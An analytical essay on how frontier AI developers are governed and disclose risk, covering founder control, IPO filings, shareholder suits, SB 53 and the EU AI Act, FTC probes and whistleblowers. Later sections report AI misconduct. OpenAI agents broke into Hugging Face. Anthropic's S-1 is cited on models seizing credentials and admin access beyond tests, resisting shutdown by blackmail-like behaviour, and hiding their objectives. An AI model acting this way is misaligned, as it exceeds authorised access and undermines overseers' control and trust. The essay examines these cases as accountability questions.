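Their prospectuses showed how badly they needed it. In 2024, Zhipu lost nearly 3 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million). It spent about seven times its revenue on research and development, mostly on computing power. MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, although much of that loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its investors' shares. Zhipu also had to disclose that the United States had restricted its access to American technology, and MiniMax had to disclose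 that Disney and other film studios were suing it for copyright infringement.

The usual explanation is that private money is scarcer in China. American investors have largely withdrawn from Chinese AI, partly because of US government restrictions, and Chinese funds often insist that a company go public by a certain date or buy back their shares. This explanation is probably right but incomplete. Moonshot, a Chinese developer of similar size, raised $500 million privately at the end of 2025 and said it was in no hurry to list. DeepSeek didn't need outside investors because its founder's hedge fund paid its bills. An IPO was also attractive as well as necessary, since Hong Kong had made it easier for young technology companies to list, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day.

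### Protecting whatever the founder wants

The main objection to founder control is that it protects the founder's wishes, whatever they are. In October 2025 Meta's market value fell by $214 billion as investors became alarmed by its spending on AI. Zuckerberg did not have to change course, and in January Meta announced that it would spend up to $135 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, nearly twice as much as the year before. His votes protected him from short-term pressure, as defenders of founder control say they should, and he used that protection to build AI faster.

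Founder control also shuts out investors who want more caution. In 2026 a group of Alphabet shareholders led by a Canadian church pension plan asked the company to give a board committee formal responsibility for AI risks, including risks to human rights. They complained that Alphabet had removed human rights from its audit committee's duties the previous October. The board replied that all the directors already discuss AI regularly, and the proposal failed. Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, but no such proposal can pass without the support of at least one of them.

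Defenders answer that founders think further ahead than fund managers, and that the companies founders control have done well. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after their IPOs, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns. Good shareholder returns also aren't evidence that a company was careful.

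Alphabet and Meta also point to their independent directors, who hold seven of Alphabet's ten board seats and were eleven of Meta's twelve nominees in 2026. These directors can question a risky release, and a founder might listen, but they need the founders' votes to keep their seats.

A better defense is that safety should not depend on a company's legal form. Governments can set the same rules for every developer, and a founder with 60% of the votes has to obey them. Such rules would also apply to DeepSeek and other private companies, which no American trust or nonprofit can control. This argument is convincing where governments have adopted such rules and enforce them, but Anthropic's founders did not think this was yet true of AI when they set up their trust.

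## The case for outside scrutiny

OpenAI, Anthropic and the founder-controlled companies all rely on insiders, or people insiders initially chose, to stop a dangerous decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that selecting Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Ellen Aprill said in the same article that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

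Some people conclude that frontier developers should go public, so that auditors, analysts, short sellers and shareholders' lawyers can examine them. Others think no form of ownership provides enough scrutiny, and that the law should require every developer, listed or not, to report on safety. The two views are compatible, and shareholder lawsuits work much better when a regulator has already collected the facts.

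### What investors might uncover

Marta Khomyn, a finance lecturer at Adelaide University, made the case in Asia Times for listing in June 2026, the week SpaceX sold its shares. A listed developer has to tell investors about risks that a private one can keep to itself, and investors can sue if it misleads them. She also expects investors to care about AI safety because a disaster would affect them too.

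*Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025) uses the example of Wells Fargo, the listed American bank that opened millions of fake customer accounts. Regulators and investors could then use an "accountability infrastructure" that does not exist for private firms. The wishlist for Anthropic includes publishing safety figures as well as financial accounts, such as how often people try to get around its models' safeguards and how often the models produce something harmful. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) uses the SEC's cybersecurity rules as a model for how companies could report AI incidents.

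Each kind of outsider looks for something different. Auditors check the annual accounts, and analysts question executives every quarter and compare their answers with the previous quarter's. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, for example by borrowing a share, selling it for $100 and buying it back for $70 before returning it. Someone who suspected that a developer's safety claims were false could therefore make money by proving it, although short sellers can also profit from a false alarm.

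It is very hard to short a private company. Altman said in 2025 that he sometimes wished OpenAI were public so that its critics could short the stock, and that he "would love to see them get burned on that" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public*).

Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, objected that nobody had formally audited Anthropic's 2026 results when it filed. But he drew much of his case from the filings themselves, including footnotes that revealed nearly $900 billion in spending commitments. A critic of OpenAI would have no such footnotes to read. Audits are also limited to checking whether the accounts are right, and don't directly test whether the models are safe.

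The best evidence that exposure to investors can make a company safer comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include injuries and safety citations in their reports to investors. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study that compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to comply. The rule cut citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, so the improvement probably cost the companies money.

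The same safety records were already on a regulator's website, where few investors looked. When a company also reported a citation in an SEC filing, the typical share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the citation appeared only on the website. Mutual funds sold more than twice as much of their holdings after a company filed notice of an especially serious danger.

This gives the argument for listing some support, but Congress told mine owners exactly what to count. No such rule exists for AI, and a developer largely decides for itself which safety problems would matter to investors.

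### How a shareholder lawsuit works

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling shares. Suppose a listed developer tells investors in March that none of its models has ever escaped a test environment, although its executives know that one did in January. An investor buys 1,000 shares at $100 each. In June a journalist reveals the escape, and the share price falls to $80.

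If nothing else explains the fall, the investor can argue that the lie made each share $20 too expensive, and claim $20,000. Everyone else who bought between March and June and still held the shares has a similar claim, and one lawsuit can represent them all. If they bought 100 million shares between them, the company faces a claim for $2 billion.

The investors must show that the statement was false, that it mattered, and that the executives knew it was false or were reckless about it. They usually don't have to show that they each read it, because courts have presumed since *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, that the price of a widely traded stock reflects what the company has said publicly. They also don't have to show that the lie raised the price. Chambers' *New York*, a guide to securities litigation, explains that many investors instead claim that the lie kept the price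 from falling, and point to the later drop as evidence.

One real case involved Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), the public learned the full account only after California suspended Cruise's permit. GM's investors sued that December, and in March 2025 a federal court let key parts of their case go ahead.

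The court relied on the reports that Cruise had to make to federal and state regulators. The investors could compare these reports with Cruise's public statements and argue that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it. Without the reports, the investors would have had a much weaker case and might not have learned about the dragging.

A lawsuit like this has a big advantage over a shareholder vote because Page, Brin, Zuckerberg, Musk and Anthropic's founders can defeat nearly any shareholder proposal but can't vote down a fraud claim. The sums can also be large enough for a board to notice. Khomyn cites the $2.43 billion that Bank of America paid to settle a suit over its purchase of Merrill Lynch.

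### When a lawsuit fails

A developer that says nothing is hard to sue. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that forbids misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Khomyn's claim that investors can sue a company that fails to disclose a risk that later materializes is therefore too broad.

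Companies also face fairly little legal risk from vague statements. Keystone, a consulting firm, notes that courts often throw out claims over upbeat remarks that can't be proved true or false. In the Cruise case, the court let investors sue over the company's claim of "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines that term, but not over "fully driverless", which it thought investors would understand to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

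Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend plain, nontechnical language, which is harder to measure against a definition. The threat of lawsuits might therefore make a developer's safety statements less informative. A company gives its shareholders something to sue over if it publishes the exact rate at which its model deceives testers, but not if it says only that it "takes safety seriously".

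Shareholders also have no loss to claim unless the share price falls. If the public learned that a developer had hidden its model's ability to hack banks, the price could rise, because some investors might decide that the model was more valuable than they had thought. When shareholders do win, the company or its insurers pay the money to investors, so the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged would get nothing from the shareholders' suit.

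Procedural rules create more obstacles. Under a separate law, people who buy shares can sue over a false S-1 without proving that anyone lied. But Skadden's *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch* predicts fights over "tracing", the requirement that buyers show their shares were sold under that S-1. This is very difficult once employees' older shares trade on the same exchange. Skadden also expects the SEC's reversal on mandatory arbitration to bring changes. If companies can make shareholders take disputes to a private arbitrator, much of the evidence may never become public.

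Investors in a private company can also sue under Rule 10b-5, but they usually have no daily share price to cite as evidence and can't rely on the presumption from *Basic*. There are also fewer of them, and they may prefer to settle quietly with a company they still hope to make money from.

### Losses to the company and harm to others

The more basic reply to the listing argument is that investors care about harm mainly when it costs the company money. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested this with 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm. They used language models to classify each incident, then checked whether the companies involved had mentioned that type of risk in their SEC filings before the incident or in the next filing after it.

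The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes of driver-assistance software, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned investors about. That month, changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of harm Alphabet did not mention before or afterward.

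Filings have improved in other respects. The companies failed to mention the relevant risk in 68% of incidents in 2022, but in 26% in the first half of 2026. The figure for harms to society has stayed near 100%. Allmendinger and colleagues suspect that those harms cost the companies nothing, but they cannot rule out that the companies left out risks they should have disclosed.

In the mining study, by contrast, investors plainly reacted to injuries to workers. This may be because Congress forced the companies to publish their injury numbers and mine owners can be held liable for injured miners, while nobody in particular can sue over a weakened press. By this logic, investors should care about an accident with a frontier model that could bankrupt the developer. But they can lose only what they invested, and a bad enough accident could do far more harm to everyone else.

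Listing would also leave out many developers. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was involved in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Rules for every developer

In *Fear Itself*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Wilkins (2026) argues that AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Lawsuits normally begin after the damage, but the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate frontier developers and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls such a system "urgently required".

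Legislatures have so far passed more modest laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they are publicly listed. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, while several technology industry groups opposed it.

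Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has tighter deadlines (Pao and colleagues). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

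The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, any material change to it with reasons within 30 days, and a report on each new frontier model | The same | A summary of the training data |
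| What they send officials | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of these assessments, normally every three months | Technical documents on request |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |

Most of the incident reports go to officials, and the public may never see them. The reports can still help investors, as the Cruise case showed. Pao and colleagues warn companies that a court can compare every report they make under these laws with what they told shareholders. A listed developer that understates an incident to investors would therefore take a bigger risk in a state with a reporting law.

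### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can investigate almost any business that may have deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, both then private, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. According to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

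Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and change how the company designs its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC can subpoena internal emails and test results that no company would put in an S-1. It does not need a drop in share price to act, and it can question a private company as easily as a listed one. But it usually keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so the public may learn little from the inquiry for years.

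### Employees who report problems

Regulators and investors often learn of a problem only because an employee tells them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act also protects employees of private companies, but only if they have reported to the SEC. A listing therefore mainly helps people who raise a problem with their manager first, as most employees probably would.

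Both laws are meant to protect investors. Neither protects an engineer who tells her manager that a model is dangerous. If she says that the company told investors the model had passed a test it failed, Sarbanes-Oxley probably protects her, provided the company is listed.

SB 53 protects employees at both listed and private developers who report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the authority to investigate. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, and directors must receive quarterly summaries of employees' reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

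However, the law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for this. A salesperson who came across evidence of a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, though much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal.

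### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not describe the violations, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

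The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

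Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company that lets in outside investigators has to be able to set rules about confidential material, or it will stop inviting them. But it could also easily use such rules against someone who had been too frank.

Whistleblower laws may not help much here. OpenAI is private, so Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply, and even at a listed company it would not cover a safety warning unrelated to investors. SB 53 might well cover all three as safety staff, but METR is a private organization and isn't on the law's list of protected recipients. Any claim would probably have to rest on warnings they gave inside OpenAI or to the authorities, and neither side has publicly described any such warning. Adding approved outside evaluators to SB 53's list would close this gap, which going public would not have done.

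### Thin duties and thin reports

The usual objection to regulation is that companies meet weak legal duties with uninformative reports. Many already do this when they warn investors about AI risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a Maastricht University study of more than 30,000 annual reports, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of those warnings were generic or included little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

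SB 53 failed an early test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in hurt nobody physically.

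OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). That deserves some credit, though it is easier for a company to support rules that its competitors would also have to follow.

The penalties under California's SB 53 are small as well. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which OpenAI took in roughly every 40 minutes in 2025, so a company might reasonably treat a fine as a minor expense. That would not be reasonable in the EU, which can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or nearly $400 million based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

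Thin reports are a good reason to ask companies better questions. The mining rule relied on simple counts that a company could not easily fudge. A frontier developer could similarly have to report how many times its agents had left a test environment, or how many of its training runs nobody was monitoring, and independent inspectors could check the answers. In August METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, but only because OpenAI had chosen to invite it in, which no American law required.

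## What a listed developer must reveal about its plans and safety research

American securities law requires a listed company to describe its finances and largest commitments in detail, which gives a developer that wants to keep its roadmap from competitors a reason to stay private. The law requires much less disclosure about research, and a listed developer can often keep the results of its safety tests to itself.

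### What the rules require

Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of topics for company filings, sets most of the requirements for an S-1 and for the annual and quarterly reports that follow. Many of them cover only material information, which is information a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. If an event may not happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A 2% chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company could be material, while a 50% chance of releasing a minor product two weeks late probably isn't.

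A developer has to describe its business, including its progress on new products if that is material. It has to list risk factors, the main reasons its shares are a risky purchase. When its managers discuss the accounts, they have to explain known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect revenue, profit or cash, as well as large payments the company has already committed to make. The company also has to file copies of its most important contracts.

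After listing, a company must report a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The US attorney general can delay the report to protect national security or public safety. The rule covers the company's own systems and data, so a listed developer would probably have to report it if thieves copied its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If its agents broke into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the break-in itself would probably not trigger the rule.

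### What a company can keep to itself

US federal law imposes no general duty on companies to publish material information as soon as it arises. A company must disclose it when a form requires it, when silence would make its earlier statements misleading, or when it is selling its own shares. Otherwise it can often wait for the next quarterly report and leave out anything no form requires. Listed companies in the European Union, by contrast, must normally publish inside information as soon as possible. Nasdaq's rules also call for prompt disclosure of material news, but they let a company delay for good business reasons as long as it can keep the news secret, and shareholders generally can't sue to enforce them.

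Companies can also black out parts of the contracts they file without the SEC's advance permission, though its staff can ask to see the full text. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that every redaction in Anthropic's filing relied on a rule for information that the company treats as confidential and considers not material. Anthropic used it to withhold figures that competitors would value: the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets that can govern $30 billion of funding from Google, and the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's money.

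Regulation FD, in force since 2000, bars executives of a listed company from giving material news to favored investors or analysts before the public gets it. If an executive reveals such news by accident, the company must publish it promptly, normally within a day. The ban does not cover people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so a listed developer can still show secret test results to an outside evaluator. It could brief a large shareholder on the same terms, but most fund managers would rather not be told, because they would then be unable to trade until the news came out.

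### A proposal for fewer reports

A listed company now files three quarterly reports a year, plus an annual report that covers the final quarter. Large companies have 40 days after each quarter ends to file, according to Mondaq. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that the agency also asked whether to restrict the option to certain groups, such as smaller companies.

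By August 8, 99.5% of more than 170,000 comment letters opposed the SEC's proposal to allow semiannual reporting, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. It was still a proposal in late November, when accounting professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the change's benefits and understated its harms.

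A frontier developer's finances can change sharply within three months. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A listed company that reported twice a year would not have had to publish the third-quarter loss separately, only as part of its full-year results in early 2027.

### Sorting some examples

Suppose a listed developer worth $500 billion has five things it would prefer not to discuss.

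| Invented example | Must it reveal this? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 billion computing contract that its business depends on | Yes, apart from some terms | It must file the contract but can black out confidential details that are not material, such as some prices |
| The architecture of an unreleased model | No | It can say that it is developing a new model without explaining how the model works |
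| A safety test that an unreleased model failed | Depends | It depends on what the company has told investors and how much the failure could cost |
| A planned three-month pause in training | Depends | It depends on the effect on revenue and on any release date the company has announced |
| Thieves copy the weights of its best model | Almost certainly | The theft would be a cyber incident, and at this company hardly anything could be more material |

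The failed test is the most important of these for safety. If the developer retrains the model in two weeks and has never made a claim about the behavior, it can probably stay silent. It has a problem if it has told investors that its models never deceive testers. It may also have a problem if it has only warned that a model *could* deceive testers, because that wording suggests none has done so yet.

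In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and did not disclose it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that describes a dangerous behavior as hypothetical after seeing it in its own laboratory. This gives a listed developer a good reason to report at least some safety failures, although a sentence or two might be enough.

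No disclosure form has a specific item for a pause in training, so a listed developer could sometimes keep one secret. It would probably have to discuss the delay as a known trend in its next quarterly report if the new model was expected to bring in a tenth of next year's revenue, but it might never have to mention a pause that affected only an experimental model. In any case, the company could not safely sell shares a few days before announcing a costly pause that it had already planned.

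On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next big training run. He gave the length of the delay and the reasons for it, which is probably more than the company would have had to disclose in a quarterly report.

### What Anthropic's S-1 revealed about computing

The computing contracts in Anthropic's filing reveal some of the company's plans. In October the company described its commitments one by one but left the total blank, and reporters calculated different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also identified the company's plans for its own data centers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases.

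An amendment on November 2 gave the company's own total of $895.4 billion, including deals signed after the end of September. Substantially all of it was for computing and infrastructure. The commitment to Google's cloud alone had grown from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

The amendment also made the timing clearer. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the year after September 30. About $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, was for arrangements that someone could still terminate, or that depended on a supplier first getting financing, buildings or permits. Almost all of that would fall due after September 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*). A competitor could learn from this roughly how fast Anthropic planned to expand and which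 part of the expansion was uncertain, but not what Anthropic planned to train.

Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, which it said cost much more than computing under its longer contracts. It did not name the supplier, but SpaceX's accounts for the same quarter showed $5.03 billion of revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the two figures were close but did not conclude that they described the same purchase. It also worked out that Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that either side could end them with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

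Staying private would not have prevented competitors from piecing together this kind of information from filings. Anthropic's suppliers and investors are mostly listed, and they have to explain their own large deals. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, found 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, when the company was still private and had published no accounts. The same is presumably true of OpenAI, which buys from and is partly owned by listed companies. A listing puts the information in one place and makes the company answerable for it, but a determined competitor would already have had much of it.

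The most useful disclosures for investors compared these commitments with Anthropic's income. As of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, and many could cut their usage with little or no notice. Kahn describes the mismatch as a serious risk if demand slows. These fixed bills, like heavy borrowing, also make it more expensive to keep a finished model off the market.

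The exhibits to Anthropic's S-1 also let public investors read the agreements behind its governance, including the founders' agreement and the trust agreement, which had been secret until then. According to Rijo, other exhibits revealed that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities and that employees lose their special voting stock if they leave for a rival.

### AI-driven research and misbehaving models

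Anthropic used 69,800 words to describe its risks in its IPO filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Much of Anthropic's text is the usual material about competition and lawsuits, but some of it is unlike anything in an ordinary prospectus.

The most important addition came in the November amendment, where Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It based this on internal estimates and on what it expected from future models. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report that translated the passage at length, adds that Anthropic did not think any existing model had met the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had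 previously failed to notice promptly when its research sped up, and said it was considering a change to the policy to ensure that humans stay in control of frontier development.

In its risk report that summer, Anthropic had rated the overall risk from automated research as low and did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. It was less confident than before, though, because its models had become too capable for its best tests (Webull). By November it was warning that a threshold might be close. People who care about safety learned this from a document written for investors, and Anthropic could have been liable for leaving out something material.

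Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. According to Mills, Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight. A separate Anthropic post about three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations is listed beside the company's June notice of its confidential filing.

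Anthropic also admits in the filing that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, sometimes in an attempt to resist being shut down. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". They also do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports these admissions and quotes a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

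Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had violated its usage policy. On revenue of about $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The violations could range from trivial to alarming, and Anthropic did not break the figure down by quarter. But a private developer would have had little reason to publish the estimate, and outsiders can compare it with next year's figure.

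The S-1's discussion of political risk covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Nolan, the company had declined to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned that the dispute could damage its reputation and drive away customers whatever the final ruling.

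### How frank was it?

Mowshowitz thought these risk factors were too mild, though reporters called them the wildest in history. He noticed that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down how much it was willing to give up for safety. He thought it was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

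Both reactions seem fair. A prospectus that mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is unusual. But "could pose" is very mild wording given that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

Commentators had expected lawyers to struggle with the risk factors. The State of AI, a newsletter, argued before the filing that if Anthropic used its researchers' own language in a prospectus, it would give every short seller and plaintiff's lawyer a signed admission that its product might be catastrophically dangerous. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included mock risk factors, beginning with the collapse of civilization.

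Yet liability also encourages companies to include warnings, since shareholders can hardly complain that a company hid a danger it disclosed. It does less to encourage precise evidence, which gives shareholders more to dispute. The likely result is a very long list of possible disasters with few measurements, which is what Anthropic produced. Anthropic even conceded in its draft prospectus that the returns on safety investment were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Skeptics quoted by IT之家 worry instead that telling investors about imminent self-improving AI is partly advertising.

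### Cheaper capital or better-kept secrets

Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter's *Innovation and Communication* (1983) models this choice for a company that needs outside money for a research race and knows more about its chances than investors do. If the company shows investors some of what it knows, they will pay more for its shares, but competitors see the same information and become more likely to win. The company therefore reveals only part of its knowledge. Investors believe what it reveals because a weaker company would have less to show.

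In an invented example, a strong developer needs $100 billion. If it raises the money and keeps its plans secret, it will be worth $1,000 billion. Investors can't tell it apart from a weak developer that would be worth $500 billion, and they think the two are equally likely, so they value it at $750 billion. The developer therefore has to sell them 13.3% of the company, leaving its existing owners with 86.7%, which is really worth $867 billion.

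Now suppose it publishes its chip contracts. This persuades investors that it is the strong developer, but it also helps competitors prepare, which costs the developer $20 billion. If it also published its research plans, competitors could copy them, and the total cost would rise to $60 billion.

| What the developer publishes | True value of the company | Share sold to raise $100 billion | What existing owners keep |
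|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 billion | 13.3% | $867 billion |
| Chip contracts | $980 billion | 10.2% | $880 billion |
| Chip contracts and research plans | $940 billion | 10.6% | $840 billion |

The developer does best by publishing the contracts and keeping the research secret. US rules require roughly that much disclosure, so going public may harm it very little.

If the developer needs to raise only $10 billion, it should instead keep its contracts private, because selling shares at the lower valuation costs its owners about $3 billion, much less than the $20 billion it would lose by publishing them. Alphabet is in roughly this position, since it can fund AI from its other profits, and it publishes no separate accounts for Google DeepMind.

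Silence can also cost a developer's owners money once investors expect every strong developer to publish something, because investors may then assume that a silent one is weak. They would value it at $500 billion and demand 20% of the company for their $100 billion. That would leave its owners with $800 billion, less than they would have if the company published everything.

This example leaves out that private developers can show their plans to a few investors in confidence and get a fair price without leaking anything, so their owners would keep $900 billion. This is the best version of the roadmap argument, and it explains why a developer might be happy with private money even at a slightly lower price.

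In practice, the biggest investors in AI know each other's secrets rather well. Microsoft owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia, another Anthropic shareholder, sells chips to most of the industry. A confidentiality agreement can stop an investor from passing on a document, but its executives will still remember what they read when they decide how many chips to make or which companies to fund.

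Every leak also counts as a loss in the model, because it is built from the company's point of view. For everyone else, the effect depends on what leaks. The race may speed up if a competitor learns how to train a more capable AI system, but the competitor's own systems may become safer if it learns why an AI system deceived its testers. Protecting the roadmap is therefore a decent reason to keep training methods secret, but a poor one for keeping safety findings secret.

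### OpenAI publishes its research progress

OpenAI said a great deal about its research in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that private companies value secrecy less than the roadmap argument implies.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. No securities rule would have required it to publish that target. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

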